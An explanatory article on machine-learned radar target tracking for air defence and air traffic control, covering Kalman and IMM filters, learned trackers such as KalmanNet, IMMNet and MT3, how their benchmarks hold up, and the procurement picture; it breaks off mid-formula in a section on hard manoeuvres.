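# Machine-learned target tracking in air defence and air traffic surveillance: reliability, validation and human oversight

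## What does a tracker do, and which parts are now learned?

Target tracking software, called a tracker, uses noisy and partly false sensor reports to work out where moving objects are, how fast they are going and which is which. It produces an air picture, which is the full set of tracks on an operator's screen. Each track is a running estimate of one object's position, velocity and identity. Air traffic control centres rely on trackers to keep airliners apart, and air defence units rely on them to find aircraft, drones and missiles, to tell friend from enemy, and sometimes to open fire.

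Most trackers are based on the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman developed in the late 1950s. *AI-Aided Kalman Filters* (Shlezinger, Revach and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Apollo programme's small onboard computers used an extended version of it to estimate the spacecraft's trajectory. Researchers now replace parts of the filter with trained neural networks. A learned tracker is a tracker with at least one trained part.

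### One aircraft through the chain

A jet flies at 250 metres per second through the coverage of a surveillance radar, whose antenna sweeps past it every few seconds. On each sweep, the radar receives an echo from the jet along with clutter, meaning reflections from rain, birds, waves and hillsides, and the receiver adds noise. A detector compares the strength of each return with a threshold and reports whatever exceeds it as a plot. A plot holds little more than a range, a bearing and a time. It may be a false alarm, and on some sweeps the jet produces no plot. Lowering the threshold catches weaker targets but also lets in more false alarms.

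The tracker next decides which plot belongs to which track, a step called data association. It predicts where each existing track should be, draws a region called a gate around that position, and considers only the plots inside. The simplest rule assigns the nearest plot to the track. Probabilistic data association instead uses every plot in the gate, weighted by the probability that it came from the target, and a joint version does this for several neighbouring tracks together. Multiple hypothesis tracking keeps several possible assignments and uses plots from later sweeps to choose between them. A plot that fits no existing track starts a tentative one. A typical rule confirms a tentative track after three matching plots in five sweeps, and deletes a confirmed track after about three misses in a row.

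State estimation then combines the chosen plot with the prediction to give a new position and velocity. If other sources cover the same sky, such as a second radar, an infrared camera or the positions that many aircraft broadcast, sensor fusion merges their reports or their finished tracks into one estimate. A small misalignment between two radars can make one jet appear as two tracks.

Identification attaches a label to a track. A civil aircraft reports its own identity by transponder, and a military one may answer an IFF query, a coded radio challenge used to separate friend from foe. If there is no reply, operators and software use flight plans, speed, height and radar signature instead. The label stays with the track and its number, so if the track shifts to the wrong aircraft, the label does too.

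The track then appears on a display. A controller uses it to issue headings and heights, while an air defence crew may pass it to a fire-control radar or a missile. These uses need different levels of accuracy. The SIAP System Engineering Task Force wrote *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003), a US military standard for scoring air pictures, mainly for general situational awareness, and warned that advanced engagements might need modified definitions.

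### Predicting and correcting

A motion model narrows down where an object can be between measurements. *State Estimation* (Li, 2026) gives the example of something that was in Shanghai an hour ago. A hypersonic missile could now be anywhere on Earth, while an aeroplane would be somewhere in East Asia, probably around Wuhan if it had been heading west.

The Kalman filter does this with numbers, in two steps that repeat at every measurement. In the notation of Shlezinger and colleagues, the prediction step moves the state estimate x̂ (position and velocity, say) and its covariance Σ (the filter's stated uncertainty) forward in time:

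$$\hat{x}_{t|t-1} = F\,\hat{x}_{t-1|t-1}, \qquad \Sigma_{t|t-1} = F\,\Sigma_{t-1|t-1}F^{\top} + Q$$

F is the motion model. Q is the process noise, an allowance for motion that the model leaves out. The update step then corrects the prediction with the new measurement y:

$$S_t = H\,\Sigma_{t|t-1}H^{\top} + R, \qquad K_t = \Sigma_{t|t-1}H^{\top}S_t^{-1}$$

$$\hat{x}_{t|t} = \hat{x}_{t|t-1} + K_t\,(y_t - H\hat{x}_{t|t-1}), \qquad \Sigma_{t|t} = \Sigma_{t|t-1} - K_t S_t K_t^{\top}$$

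H converts a state into the measurement that state should produce, and R is the sensor's error covariance. The innovation is the difference between the actual and predicted measurements. The gain, K, sets how much of the innovation goes into the new estimate.

A one-dimensional example shows how the gain works. The jet flies a straight course at a fixed 250 m/s, so its distance along the course is the only unknown. The last estimate was 10,000 m, with a standard error of 72 m. The prediction for one second later is 10,250 m. Process noise with a standard deviation of 54 m raises the predicted error to 90 m, because variances add (72² + 54² = 90²). The radar's error is 120 m. The new plot is at 10,400 m, so the innovation is 150 m.

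The gain is 90² / (90² + 120²) = 0.36. The filter therefore moves its estimate 36% of the way from prediction to plot, to 10,304 m, and the standard error falls back to 72 m. If less process noise reduced the predicted error to 40 m, the gain would be 0.10 and the same plot would shift the estimate by 15 m. With a predicted error of 160 m, the gain would be 0.64 and the shift 96 m. A full filter also estimates velocity, using a second entry in the gain to turn part of each innovation into a change of speed.

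The same quantities determine the size of the gate. Here S is 150², so a gate of three standard deviations extends 450 m either side of the prediction. Suppose it contains two plots, one 150 m ahead of the prediction and one 100 m behind, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3 of having come from the jet. That leaves a 0.1 probability that neither did. Probabilistic data association weights each plot's innovation by its probability, which gives 0.6 × 150 − 0.3 × 100 = 60 m, and moves the estimate forward by about 22 m.

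For linear motion and Gaussian noise, no other estimator has a smaller mean squared error than the Kalman filter. But the filter treats a pilot's turn as random and independent from one second to the next, although it is neither. Blair (2023) explains in *Filter Design for Radar Tracking of Maneuvering Targets* that the stated covariance is therefore too large while the target flies straight and too small while it manoeuvres. The second error is the dangerous one because the prediction continues straight while the target curves away, and after a few updates the target's plots fall outside the gate. The tracker then has no plots to correct its prediction and drops the track.

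More process noise keeps the gate wide and the gain high, but makes the track jumpier in straight flight. Blair gives the example of a target that can accelerate at 40 m/s² (about four times gravity), seen once a second by a radar with 120 m errors. For a filter that assumes nearly constant velocity, Blair recommends process noise between about 37 and 84 m/s². The low end keeps the worst error in a sustained manoeuvre to roughly the radar's own error, and the high end minimises that worst error. In Blair's simulations, adding acceleration to the state hardly changed the peak position error, and tracking stayed degraded for a while after the manoeuvre ended.

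A wide gate also admits more clutter. Pulford's *A Survey of Manoeuvring Target Tracking Methods* (2015, first written in 1998) points out that the aims of detecting manoeuvres and associating plots partly conflict, because one false plot off to the side looks just like the start of a turn.

### Several motion models at once

Trackers usually handle manoeuvres with an interacting multiple model (IMM) filter, which runs several Kalman filters in parallel, each with its own motion model. *Optical Target Tracking by Scheduled Range Measurements* (2017) uses a typical set of models: nearly constant velocity, nearly constant acceleration, and a turn in the horizontal plane.

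*Reference-Filter-Driven Transition Probabilities for IMM-Based Satellite Maneuver Detection* (2026) lists the four steps of each cycle. Interaction gives every filter a starting point blended from all the previous estimates. Each filter then predicts and updates under its own model. Next comes a new probability for each model, and finally a combined estimate, in which each filter counts in proportion to its probability. The third step does the switching. In Pulford's notation the probability of model j at time k is

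$$\mu_j(k) = \frac{1}{c}\,\Lambda_j(k)\sum_i p_{ij}\,\mu_i(k-1)$$

where μᵢ(k−1) is the previous probability of model i, pᵢⱼ is the assumed chance of a change from model i to model j between updates, Λⱼ is the likelihood of the new plot under model j, and c makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the jet has been flying straight, and the filter gives constant velocity a probability of 0.90 and the other two models 0.05 each. Each model has a 0.9 chance of persisting and a 0.05 chance of switching to each of the others. Before the next plot arrives, the sum in the formula gives 0.815, 0.0925 and 0.0925. The jet then banks, and compared with constant velocity, the new plot is 20 times as likely under the turn model and 5 times as likely under constant acceleration. This plot raises the turn model's probability to 0.59, and a second plot with the same likelihood ratios raises it to 0.91.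 The filter does this without a separate manoeuvre detector, and it keeps all three models in use throughout.

The method's performance justifies its popularity. Pulford reports a simulation of a 90-degree turn in which IMM filters substantially reduced position error during the turn and halved it in straight flight, while an older competing method needed about ten times as much computation. IMM filters are still the standard benchmark for new methods. *Reinforcement Learning for Target Jerk Estimation in Interceptor Homing Phase* (2026), which studies a learned estimator for missile interception, compares it with an IMM filter that has seven models of how the target's acceleration might change.

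Its weakness is that an engineer has to choose the list of models in advance, along with the transition probabilities. If a target does something that isn't on the list, it gets the least bad match. A longer list does not solve this, since Pulford notes that too many models can hurt as much as too few. The studies in Pulford's survey disagree about how much the transition probabilities matter. Some found the results insensitive to them, but another found that identifying the right manoeuvre depended strongly on them.

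### How a track goes wrong

Track loss occurs when a tracker stops following a target that is still there. A track swap occurs when two tracks exchange targets, typically as aircraft cross or fly close together. If one of the tracks carries the label "friend", the label moves to the other aircraft too. A false track is one that the tracker builds from clutter or noise when no object is there.

The SIAP System Engineering Task Force turned such errors into scores for a whole air picture. Suppose there are 20 aircraft in an area and 24 tracks on the screen. Eighteen aircraft have at least one track, 21 tracks correspond to real aircraft, and three correspond to nothing. Completeness is 18/20, or 90%. Ambiguity, the number of genuine tracks per tracked aircraft, is 21/18, or about 1.17, against an ideal of 1. The share of spurious tracks is 3/24, or 12.5%. Continuity scores measure how often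 an aircraft's track number changes and how long its longest unbroken stretch of track lasts. All these scores require a true record of the aircraft for comparison, and the task force cautioned that in live exercises with uncontrolled civil traffic, analysts cannot always tell a spurious track from an unexpected airliner.

Stone Soup's *Source code for stonesoup.metricgenerator.tracktotruthmetrics*, part of an open software library for tracking research, still computes these measures. *Stone Soup* (2025) applies them to simulated radar detections of aircraft whose true paths come from real civil flight data.

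Research papers more often report a single number, the root mean square error (RMSE):

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\lVert \hat{x}_k - x_k\rVert^2}$$

where x̂ is the estimate, x the truth and N the number of comparisons. Squaring gives large errors extra weight. Nine errors of 50 m and one of 500 m average 95 m, but their RMSE is 165 m. Even so, the figure does not reveal whether the bad moment came in mid-turn, when it mattered, and a lost track contributes no errors after it disappears. A tracker that drops its hardest targets early can therefore post a better RMSE than one that hangs on to them badly.

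### Civil and military trackers face different problems

Air traffic control mostly tracks cooperative aircraft. *EUROCONTROL Specification for ATM Surveillance System Performance*, a briefing by Alford, a surveillance specialist at Airways New Zealand, sets out the European requirements for keeping aircraft three or five nautical miles apart. These requirements assume that aircraft carry the required equipment and report their identity and pressure altitude. For five-mile separation, the system must update at least every eight seconds, and preferably every six. EUROCONTROL's *Consultation* put a proposed new edition of the specification out for comment until 26 August 2026.

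Eight seconds is tolerable for airliners because they turn gently. An airliner banked at 25 degrees accelerates sideways at about 4.6 m/s², which takes it some 150 m off a straight-line prediction in that time, while the required separation is more than 9 km. A fighter or missile turning at Blair's 40 m/s² would be more than a kilometre off the prediction. Such a target sends no transponder replies, may jam the radar or fly low in the clutter, and may turn deliberately to break the track. There are also fewer recorded examples of such flying to learn from, whereas airliners fly the same routes every day.

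Civil tracking has its own difficulties. Transponders sometimes fail. Controllers also depend on long, steady tracks, and Alford notes that a run of position errors in the same direction can invalidate their predictions. But a good score on airline traffic is weak evidence of how a tracker will perform against a target that is trying to escape.

### Where learning enters

Neural networks in tracking are an old idea. In a 1998 manuscript, Pulford cited attempts to estimate a target's acceleration with a neural network, or to replace the whole Kalman filter with one, and judged the simulations unconvincing or lacking any comparison with accepted techniques. Newer work uses much larger networks and more data, and it covers every stage of the tracking chain.

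| Stage | Conventional method | What a trained model can supply | Typical result of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Threshold on echo strength | The decision whether a return is target or clutter | Missed target or false track |
| Data association | Gates and plot probabilities | Scores for matching plots to tracks | Track swap |
| Motion prediction | Fixed models of flight | The next state, or corrections to a fixed model | Lag in a turn, then track loss |
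| Filter gain | Formula using Q and R | The gain itself | Sluggish or jumpy track |
| Fusion | Weighting by stated covariance | Matching and weighting of unlike sources | Duplicate or wrongly merged tracks |
| Classification | IFF, flight plans, rules on speed and height | A label for type or identity | Wrong identity |

*Integrated Detection and Tracking Based on Radar Range-Doppler Feature* (2025) builds on detection work that includes neural-network radar detectors and machine-learned suppression of sea clutter. At the tracking stage, *Transformer Based Multi-Target Bernoulli Tracking for Maritime Radar* (2025) applies the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to following several targets at sea. *Recursive KalmanNet* (2025) keeps the Kalman filter's two steps and trains a network to supply the gain. This makes it a hybrid tracker, one that keeps the structure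 of a Kalman or IMM filter and replaces only some of its parts with learned ones.

Some trackers are neither clearly learned nor clearly conventional. Westerkam and Pedersen (2026), in *Joint Data Association and Tracking for Surveillance Radar Using Gaussian Processes*, treat association and trajectory estimation as one statistical problem, with drones near airports in mind. Their method replaces fixed equations of motion with a flexible family of smooth curves, but contains no neural network. For a single target, it outperformed a Kalman filter and a more modern method over a wide range of detection probabilities.

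The case for learning is that real motion and sensor noise seldom fit simple equations, and Shlezinger and colleagues note that Kalman-type filters degrade considerably when the assumed model is wrong. The same researchers also note that a network that replaces the whole filter needs a large training set, is hard to interpret, adapts poorly when the data change, and has limited ability to quantify its uncertainty. Hybrid designs are meant to keep the filter's strengths in these areas.

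### What is in use, and what is on order

There is much less public evidence of learned trackers in use than there is research on them. One AI tool used in combat is close to the tracking chain but is not a tracker. It relays intelligence about threats, and nothing in the Senate testimony about it indicates that it estimates tracks. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports that testimony, given by Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of US Air Force Special Operations Command. From the first day of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, a small team used AI tools to convert top-secret threat intelligence to a lower classification and send it to cockpits within two or three seconds, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for human operators. People supervised the process without handling each message. Conley said that data showed the tool had saved many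 aircraft, though the article gives no figures.

Data-sharing software has also reached operational networks. DefenseScoop's *DIU, Space Force tap 3 companies for tactical C2 prototyping effort* (2026) reports prototype awards to Anduril, DRS Raft and Snowflake for linking the Space Force's existing ground systems. Anduril says that it has already provided its Lattice software to the Space Surveillance Network, and that the software helped to integrate older systems and reduce data delays. The company describes a system that moves and combines data, and does not mention a learned tracker.

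The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, has published the most detailed statement of what the Pentagon wants next. Responses to its solicitation, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, are due on 24 September 2026. The solicitation covers space and missile threats, for which DIU says existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects". DIU wants AI-based software that fuses live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports. The software must display new data within five seconds of arrival, and preferably within two. It must also issue alerts with confidence scores, and the alerts must support three ways of working: with an analyst in the loop, with a human on the loop who supervises, or fully automated. A direct machine-to-machine link would drive automated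 command and control.

A target moving at 3 km/s covers 15 km in the five seconds before its data appear, so the position on the screen has to come from a motion model, with the weaknesses described above. DIU gives figures for delay and data volume but not for position error, track loss or false tracks. Bidders must document their models and their training and test data so that the government can evaluate them. DIU lists a demonstrated ability to validate performance on representative operational test cases only among the "differentiators" that would favour one bid over another.

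Industry has announced more work in this area than it has demonstrated. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) mentions a July partnership between Northrop Grumman and the AI firm Camgian on integrated air and missile defence, and another between BAE and Scale AI. Both are agreements to develop technology, and the article reports no test results from either.

None of these accounts establishes whether any armed force now runs a learned tracker on a live air picture, and none gives an error rate for one. Armed forces keep many tracker designs secret, so the lack of published information is little evidence either way. Civil documents leave a similar gap because the EUROCONTROL specification, as Alford summarises it, sets requirements for a system's output and includes design flexibility among its principles. A control centre could therefore publish a full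 compliance report without revealing whether its tracker uses a trained model.

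## How do learned trackers work, and how well do they score?

Learned trackers differ mainly in how much of the Kalman filter they keep. KalmanNet, which several later trackers build on, replaces only the gain.

### A network that supplies the gain

A linear Kalman filter computes its gain from F, H, Q and R, not from the plots, so an engineer could calculate every gain before the radar sends its first pulse. If the jet from the earlier example starts a hard turn, its plots drift to one side of the prediction, but the gain does not adjust. An IMM filter compensates by shifting weight between models. In *KalmanNet* (2021), Revach, Shlezinger and colleagues instead trained a neural network to compute the gain at every step.

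Their filter keeps the motion model and the measurement model but has no Q, no R and no covariance. It predicts the new state and the plot that should follow, as before. It then forms four differences:

- the new plot minus the previous plot
- the new plot minus the predicted plot, which is the innovation
- the last estimate minus the estimate before it
- the last estimate minus the prediction that it corrected

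Subtraction removes most of the predictable motion and leaves mainly the effects of noise, which determine the right gain. The first and third differences carry information about how the target moves, while the second and fourth carry information about how uncertain the estimate is. Revach and colleagues found that the best combination depends on the problem, and they used only the second and fourth in some tests.

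The differences go into gated recurrent units (GRUs). A GRU holds a memory vector, and at each step its learned gates set how much of that memory to keep and how much to overwrite. The network needs a memory because the covariance it replaces is also carried forward and updated at each step. One version of KalmanNet has a single large GRU, and another chains three smaller ones in the order of the Kalman formulas, for the process noise, the predicted covariance and the innovation covariance. In one set of tests, the single-GRU version needed about 500,000 trainable parameters and the chained version about 25,000. A last layer outputs the gain, which the usual update formula uses to correct the predicted state.

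Nobody has to know the right gain to train the network. Training compares the final estimate with the target's true state and works backwards. If Δy is the innovation and Δx is the correction that would have been exactly right, the slope of the squared error with respect to the gain is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial K}\lVert K\,\Delta y-\Delta x\rVert^2 = 2\,(K\,\Delta y-\Delta x)\,\Delta y^{\top}$$

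In the jet example, the prediction was 10,250 m, the plot was 10,400 m and the gain was 0.36. If the jet was really at 10,350 m, the filter should have corrected its prediction by 100 m but corrected it by only 54 m, so the slope is 2 × (54 − 100) × 150 = −13,800. Because the slope is negative, a larger gain would have reduced the error, and training adjusts the network to produce a larger gain.

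This requires true states. Revach and colleagues suggest computing them afterwards with slower methods, or fitting extra sensors during field trials, which an air force can do with its own aircraft but not with an enemy's.

On simulated linear problems, where no filter can beat the Kalman filter, KalmanNet came within 0.05 decibels (dB) of it. (A difference of 10 dB is a factor of ten in squared error.) KalmanNet was trained on 20-step sequences and still closely matched the Kalman filter on 200-step ones. A plain recurrent network that mapped measurements directly to states did almost as well at 20 steps, but its squared error was about 80 million times larger at 200. Much of KalmanNet's accuracy on long sequences comes from its difference inputs, since another network that used the motion model but estimated the correction directly also stayed accurate once it received differences.

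KalmanNet's advantage appears when the assumed model is wrong. In a simulation of a chaotic system, Revach and colleagues rotated the sensor by one degree but left the rotation out of the model the filters used. At the lowest noise level, the standard nonlinear Kalman filter was 22 dB worse than a correctly aligned one, and KalmanNet was about 6 dB worse.

The KalmanNet paper's one test on recorded data used a Segway robot in Michigan. The filters estimated the robot's position from noisy speed readings alone. KalmanNet's squared error was 22.2 dB, against 25.4 for a tuned Kalman filter and 40.2 for a plain recurrent network. If the unit is square metres, those are typical errors of about 13, 19 and 102 m. The test data covered 277 seconds and came from the same outing as the training data.

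The gate around a prediction is calculated from the innovation covariance S. KalmanNet does not compute S, so a radar tracker built on it also needs another way to obtain S or set the gate. KalmanNet's tests did not need a gate, because every measurement came from the target.

### Four learned filters and a transformer

*IMMNet* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) places four KalmanNets in the structure of an IMM filter. One assumes constant velocity, one constant acceleration, one a left turn and one a right turn. At each step, all four start from the same combined estimate, whereas a standard IMM filter starts each member from a different blend of the members' previous estimates. Each KalmanNet then predicts, computes its own gain and updates its estimate.

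Meanwhile, a transformer takes the last 20 plots and the last 20 combined estimates, and outputs a probability for each of the four kinds of motion. These probabilities weight the four estimates, as in an ordinary IMM filter.

The transformer replaces the likelihoods and transition probabilities in the IMM formula, so engineers don't have to choose the transition probabilities, but they still have to choose the motion models.

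Training has two stages. First, each KalmanNet trains alone on a mixture of 60% trajectories that follow its own motion model and 40% general manoeuvres. Then the whole system trains together, with a weight of 0.7 on the error in the estimated state and 0.3 on the error in identifying the current type of motion. Measuring the second error requires a correct label for the motion at every moment, which a simulator provides automatically but a radar recording does not contain.

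Zhao and colleagues generated 100,000 trajectories and published them as the 3D-LAST dataset. Each trajectory lasts 400 seconds and has three motion modes, switching at two random moments. The aircraft stay between 0.5 and 20 nautical miles (37 km) from the radar, fly at up to 340 m/s and turn at up to 10 degrees per second. Zhao and colleagues describe the speed limit as typical of civil aviation and the turn rates as standard for aircraft. An aircraft turning at the maximum rate and speed would accelerate sideways at 59 m/s², about six times gravity and 13 times the acceleration in the airliner turn described earlier.

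The standard deviation of the noise in the plots varies between trajectories, from 1 to 7 m, and IMMNet does not receive it as an input. Zhao and colleagues compared IMMNet with three versions of a standard IMM filter, each with fixed noise settings.

| Tracker | Assumed plot noise | Assumed process noise | RMSE, whole test set | RMSE, example 1 | RMSE, example 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMMNet | Learned | Learned | 0.29 m | 0.50 m | 0.24 m |
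| IMM-Accurate | 4 m | 0.2 m/s² | 1.32 m | 0.73 m | 0.59 m |
| IMM-Min | 1 m | 1 m/s² | 3.29 m | 1.37 m | 1.30 m |
| IMM-Max | 7 m | 1 m/s² | 4.55 m | 1.84 m | 1.89 m |

Across the full test set, IMMNet's error is less than a quarter of the best IMM filter's. In both example trajectories, the IMM filters' errors jump after the target's motion changes, while IMMNet's stay steady.

### Is the comparison fair?

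The simulated radar scenario is easy because it has only one target, which produces a plot at every step, and no false alarms. The tracker therefore needs no data association and cannot lose the target through missed detections or by following false plots.

The test trajectories also come from the same generator as the training trajectories, so they are new flights of the same kinds, and IMMNet has one filter for each kind the generator can produce. When an aircraft nears the edge of the permitted area or speed range, the generator makes it turn to keep it within the limits. IMMNet's transformer receives raw positions, so it could learn that aircraft about 20 nautical miles from the radar tend to turn. That would improve its results on this test set but nowhere else. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether IMMNet had learned this pattern.

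The baseline "IMM-Accurate" is supposed to use the correct noise level, but it assumes 4 m for every trajectory, which is only the average. It overstates the variance 16-fold on a trajectory with 1 m noise and understates it by a factor of three on one with 7 m noise. The other two versions of the baseline also set the process noise to five times its true value.

The transition probabilities seem to handicap the IMM filters more. All three filters give each motion model a 0.8 chance of persisting from one step to the next, which implies a change every five steps on average, but the simulated aircraft change mode only twice in 400 seconds. With one step per second, a persistence probability of about 0.99 would fit the data much better, and an engineer could easily make that change.

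The IMM filters also start from the first plot alone, which contains no velocity, although the aircraft may be flying at 340 m/s. A bad start could inflate the RMSE for the whole test set, which might partly explain why the gap is 4.6-fold there but only 1.5-fold and 2.5-fold in the two examples.

The comparison includes no other learned tracker, not even a single KalmanNet, so it cannot show how much of the improvement comes from the learned gains, how much from the transformer and how much from a badly tuned baseline.

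The measurement noise in 3D-LAST is optimistic. A surveillance radar measures range and bearing, so its sideways error grows with distance, but 3D-LAST has the same error of 1 to 7 m along all three axes at every distance. At 37 km, a sideways error of 7 m corresponds to a bearing error of about 0.01 degrees. 3D-LAST also includes height, which many surveillance radars do not measure.

*Deep Uncertainty-aware Tracking for Maneuvering Targets* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses a bearing error that scales with the width of the radar beam divided by 1.6√(2 × SNR), where SNR is the ratio of echo to noise. For a beam 1.4 degrees wide and an echo 100 times stronger than the noise, the error is roughly 0.06 degrees. This gives a sideways error of about 5 m at 5 km but 40 m at 37 km, so the simulated noise is plausible for an aircraft close to the radar and far too small for one at the edge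 of the area. Blair's example radar had errors of 120 m.

Even for such a precise radar, an error of 0.29 m is hard to reconcile with the stated settings. If the radar delivered one plot per second with 4 m noise, and the aircraft flew straight apart from random accelerations of 0.2 m/s², even the optimal filter would have a steady error of about 2.1 m per axis, or 0.7 m with 1 m noise. IMM-Accurate's 1.32 m is also below 2.1 m, so either the plots come more often than once a second or the simulated flights are smoother than the settings suggest. Zhao and colleagues do not give the interval between plots. The dataset is public, so anyone can check this and rerun the comparison against a well-tuned IMM filter.

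Such a filter is hard to outperform. Zhang and colleagues simulated aircraft that start 150 to 400 km from a radar, with noise that depends on the strength of the echo. Their IMM filter has 16 motion models and updates its assumed noise at every plot. Its error averaged 120 m on ten test targets, compared with 262 m for a transformer. The filter was more accurate than the transformer and two recurrent networks on all ten targets, although all three networks received the same information about the noise.

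Zhang and colleagues' tracker did better than the IMM filter on eight of the ten targets, with an average error of 96 m. It draws the recent plots as blurred spots in an image, each as wide as the plot's likely error, and adds the IMM filter's estimates as another layer. A network designed to find objects in photographs then locates the target, and the tracker blends that position with the IMM filter's own. The best learned tracker in this comparison therefore relies on an IMM filter, and it reduces the error by 20%, compared with the 78% reported for IMMNet.

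### Straight from plots to positions

Replacing the whole filter makes more sense when there are many objects and false alarms. The number of ways to assign plots to objects then grows faster than exponentially with time, and a conventional tracker has to discard nearly all of them. Pinto, Hess and colleagues (2021), in *Next Generation Multitarget Trackers*, built MT3, a transformer that tracks objects without listing the assignments.

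MT3 takes all the plots from the last 20 time steps, false alarms included, each with its time. The network turns each plot into a list of numbers and then repeatedly revises each list in the light of the others, an operation called attention. For plot i it computes a query vector q, and for every plot j a key k and a value v. The revised version of plot i is

$$\sum_j w_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad w_{ij}=\frac{\exp(k_j\cdot q_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(k_l\cdot q_i/\sqrt{d})}$$

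where d is the length of the vectors. The weights w add up to one. Training can shape the queries and keys so that plots from the same aircraft give each other large weights and clutter gets little, which amounts to a soft form of data association. An extra training term encourages this by rewarding the network when plots from one object end up with similar lists.

After six layers of this, MT3 picks the most promising plots as starting points. Six more layers adjust these into position estimates, each with a probability that the object exists, and MT3 reports the estimates whose probability is above 0.9. During training, an algorithm pairs the estimates with the true objects so that the total mismatch is as small as possible, then penalises position errors, missed objects and false ones. The simulator generated new examples throughout training, about 19 million windows for the harder of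 two tasks.

Pinto and colleagues compared MT3 with two leading conventional filters, which had the correct models of motion, noise and clutter. The score adds up the position errors of the objects found and adds one point for each missed or false object, so lower is better. On an easy task, the better conventional filter scored 1.267 and MT3 scored 1.277. On a harder task, with more objects, more noise and a fifth of detections missing, MT3 scored 3.66 and the same filter scored 4.08. The components of the score imply that MT3 found about 3.5 of the 5.5 objects in an average scene, while the conventional filter found 2.3. But MT3's positions were about 25% less accurate, and it reported more than twice as many false objects.

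A successor, MT3v2, adds an estimate of uncertainty to each position. *Can Deep Learning be Applied to Model-Based Multi-Object Tracking?* (Pinto, Hess and colleagues, 2022) tested it on a more realistic simulated radar with a limited field of view. MT3v2 again matched the conventional filters on simple tasks and beat them when association was harder or the measurements were less linear.

The 2021 tests of MT3 are better evidence than IMMNet's in one respect, because the conventional filters had the right settings. But the objects in those tests follow a nearly constant velocity model and do not manoeuvre. MT3 also outputs only the objects' positions at the latest moment, without track numbers. An air picture has to show that an aircraft is the same one that answered an IFF query a minute ago, so other software would have to link MT3's successive outputs.

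Other transformers of this kind follow a single manoeuvring target. Zhang and colleagues say that one of them, TrMTT, reduces the lag after a violent manoeuvre. Zhao and colleagues also cite TrMTT, and object that most such trackers depend on a fixed-length window. IMMNet's transformer uses a window of 20 steps.

### Better plots for an ordinary tracker

A learned detector is meant to give an unchanged tracker better plots. The conventional detector is the constant false-alarm rate (CFAR) test, which estimates the clutter from neighbouring cells of the radar image and sets its threshold just high enough to hold false alarms at a chosen rate. It works well when the clutter is even, but sea clutter is uneven because waves produce brief spikes that look like targets.

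*Transformer Based Multi-Target Bernoulli Tracking for Maritime Radar* uses a transformer to search each radar image for targets. The method applies a threshold to the transformer's attention weights, groups neighbouring cells into plots and passes these to a conventional multi-target filter. The paper compares this with the same filter behind a CFAR detector, using simulations of three well-separated targets in sea clutter, with echoes 3, 5 or 8 dB above the clutter. The transformer version had the lower error at all three strengths. At 3 dB the CFAR version rarely found all three targets, even when the filter was given in advance the locations where they would appear.

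In empty scenes, the transformer lost its advantage. The two versions produced false tracks at about the same rate, and CFAR did better when the filter had fixed starting points. The transformer also took 0.66 seconds per image, compared with 0.27 for CFAR. Its training images came from the same simulator as the test images and used the same three signal strengths.

Hou, Greenwood and Kumar (2024), in *Machine Learning Models for Improved Tracking from Range-Doppler Map Images*, trained one network to detect moving vehicles in airborne radar data and a second to estimate the likely error in each detection. The second network supplies R, the measurement covariance, to a conventional multiple hypothesis tracker. At about two false alarms per image, the learned detector found 86% of targets, compared with 76% for the CFAR test.

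The effect on the tracks was much larger. With eight vehicles that stopped, turned and accelerated, the average position error fell from 140 m to 10 m, and most of the false tracks disappeared. Coverage of the targets fell slightly, from 0.985 to 0.948. The baseline tracker used a fixed covariance formula and received many more false alarms. Hou and colleagues changed the detector and the covariance together, so the result does not separate the effects of the two changes.

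Their images are partly simulated because no large set of real images with labelled targets exists for this kind of radar. They measured the noise and ground clutter in a few real images and inserted simulated targets. They made 8,000 training images from eight real ones and 400 test images from four others. The clutter statistics are therefore partly based on real data, but the vehicles and their echoes are not.

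### Results on recorded radar

*Integrated Detection and Tracking Based on Radar Range-Doppler Feature* tests the same design, InDT, on both simulated and recorded echoes, so the two sets of results can be compared directly. InDT's network detects targets and gives each detection a confidence. When the average confidence is low, the Kalman filter increases its assumed measurement noise. Data association uses both how similar two echoes look and how close they are.

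In simulation, InDT could find echoes about 10 dB (ten times) weaker than a standard CFAR detector could at a similar false-alarm rate. On data recorded by a car-mounted radar in a car park, the detection rate rose from 99.5% to 99.9% for a bicycle, from 88.1% to 89.8% for a car and from 98.9% to 99.2% for a pedestrian.

The gap between those results has at least two causes. The targets in the car park were close and returned strong echoes, so the CFAR detector missed few of them and left InDT little room to improve. The reference answers also came from a CFAR detector, whose output the researchers corrected by hand. If CFAR missed a weak target, it might never have been added to the reference answers, and finding it would not have improved InDT's score. In a simulation, the position of every target is known, but for a recording the true positions have to come from another source, such as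 a second sensor or a position reported by the aircraft itself.

The tracking test on recorded data was even smaller. It used about 30 frames from a radar that records 30 per second, so it covered about one second of a pedestrian and a cyclist turning in different directions. InDT tracked them slightly better than one of the conventional filters that had been compared with MT3.

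## What happens when a target flies in ways the training data lacked?

A tracker trained on one collection of flights and sensor errors may later encounter different ones. *MetaKoopman* (2026), a paper on motion models that adapt to new conditions, defines distribution shift as a mismatch between the conditions in training and the conditions in use. For a tracker, the shift can be in the motion, if a target turns harder than any in the training set, or in the measurements, if bad weather or a jammer changes the noise. IMMNet's tests did not deliberately introduce either kind of shift.

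### A hard turn in numbers

A crewed fighter can turn at up to about 9 g, a sideways acceleration of 88 m/s². At 250 m/s, this changes the aircraft's heading by 88/250 = 0.35 radians, or about 20 degrees, every second. The fastest turns in 3D-LAST, IMMNet's training set, are at half that rate.

The aircraft flies round a circle of radius r = v²/a, which is about 708 m. If ω is the turn rate, a prediction that assumes straight flight misses after T seconds by

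$$\sqrt{(vT-r\sin\omega T)^2+(r-r\cos\omega T)^2}$$

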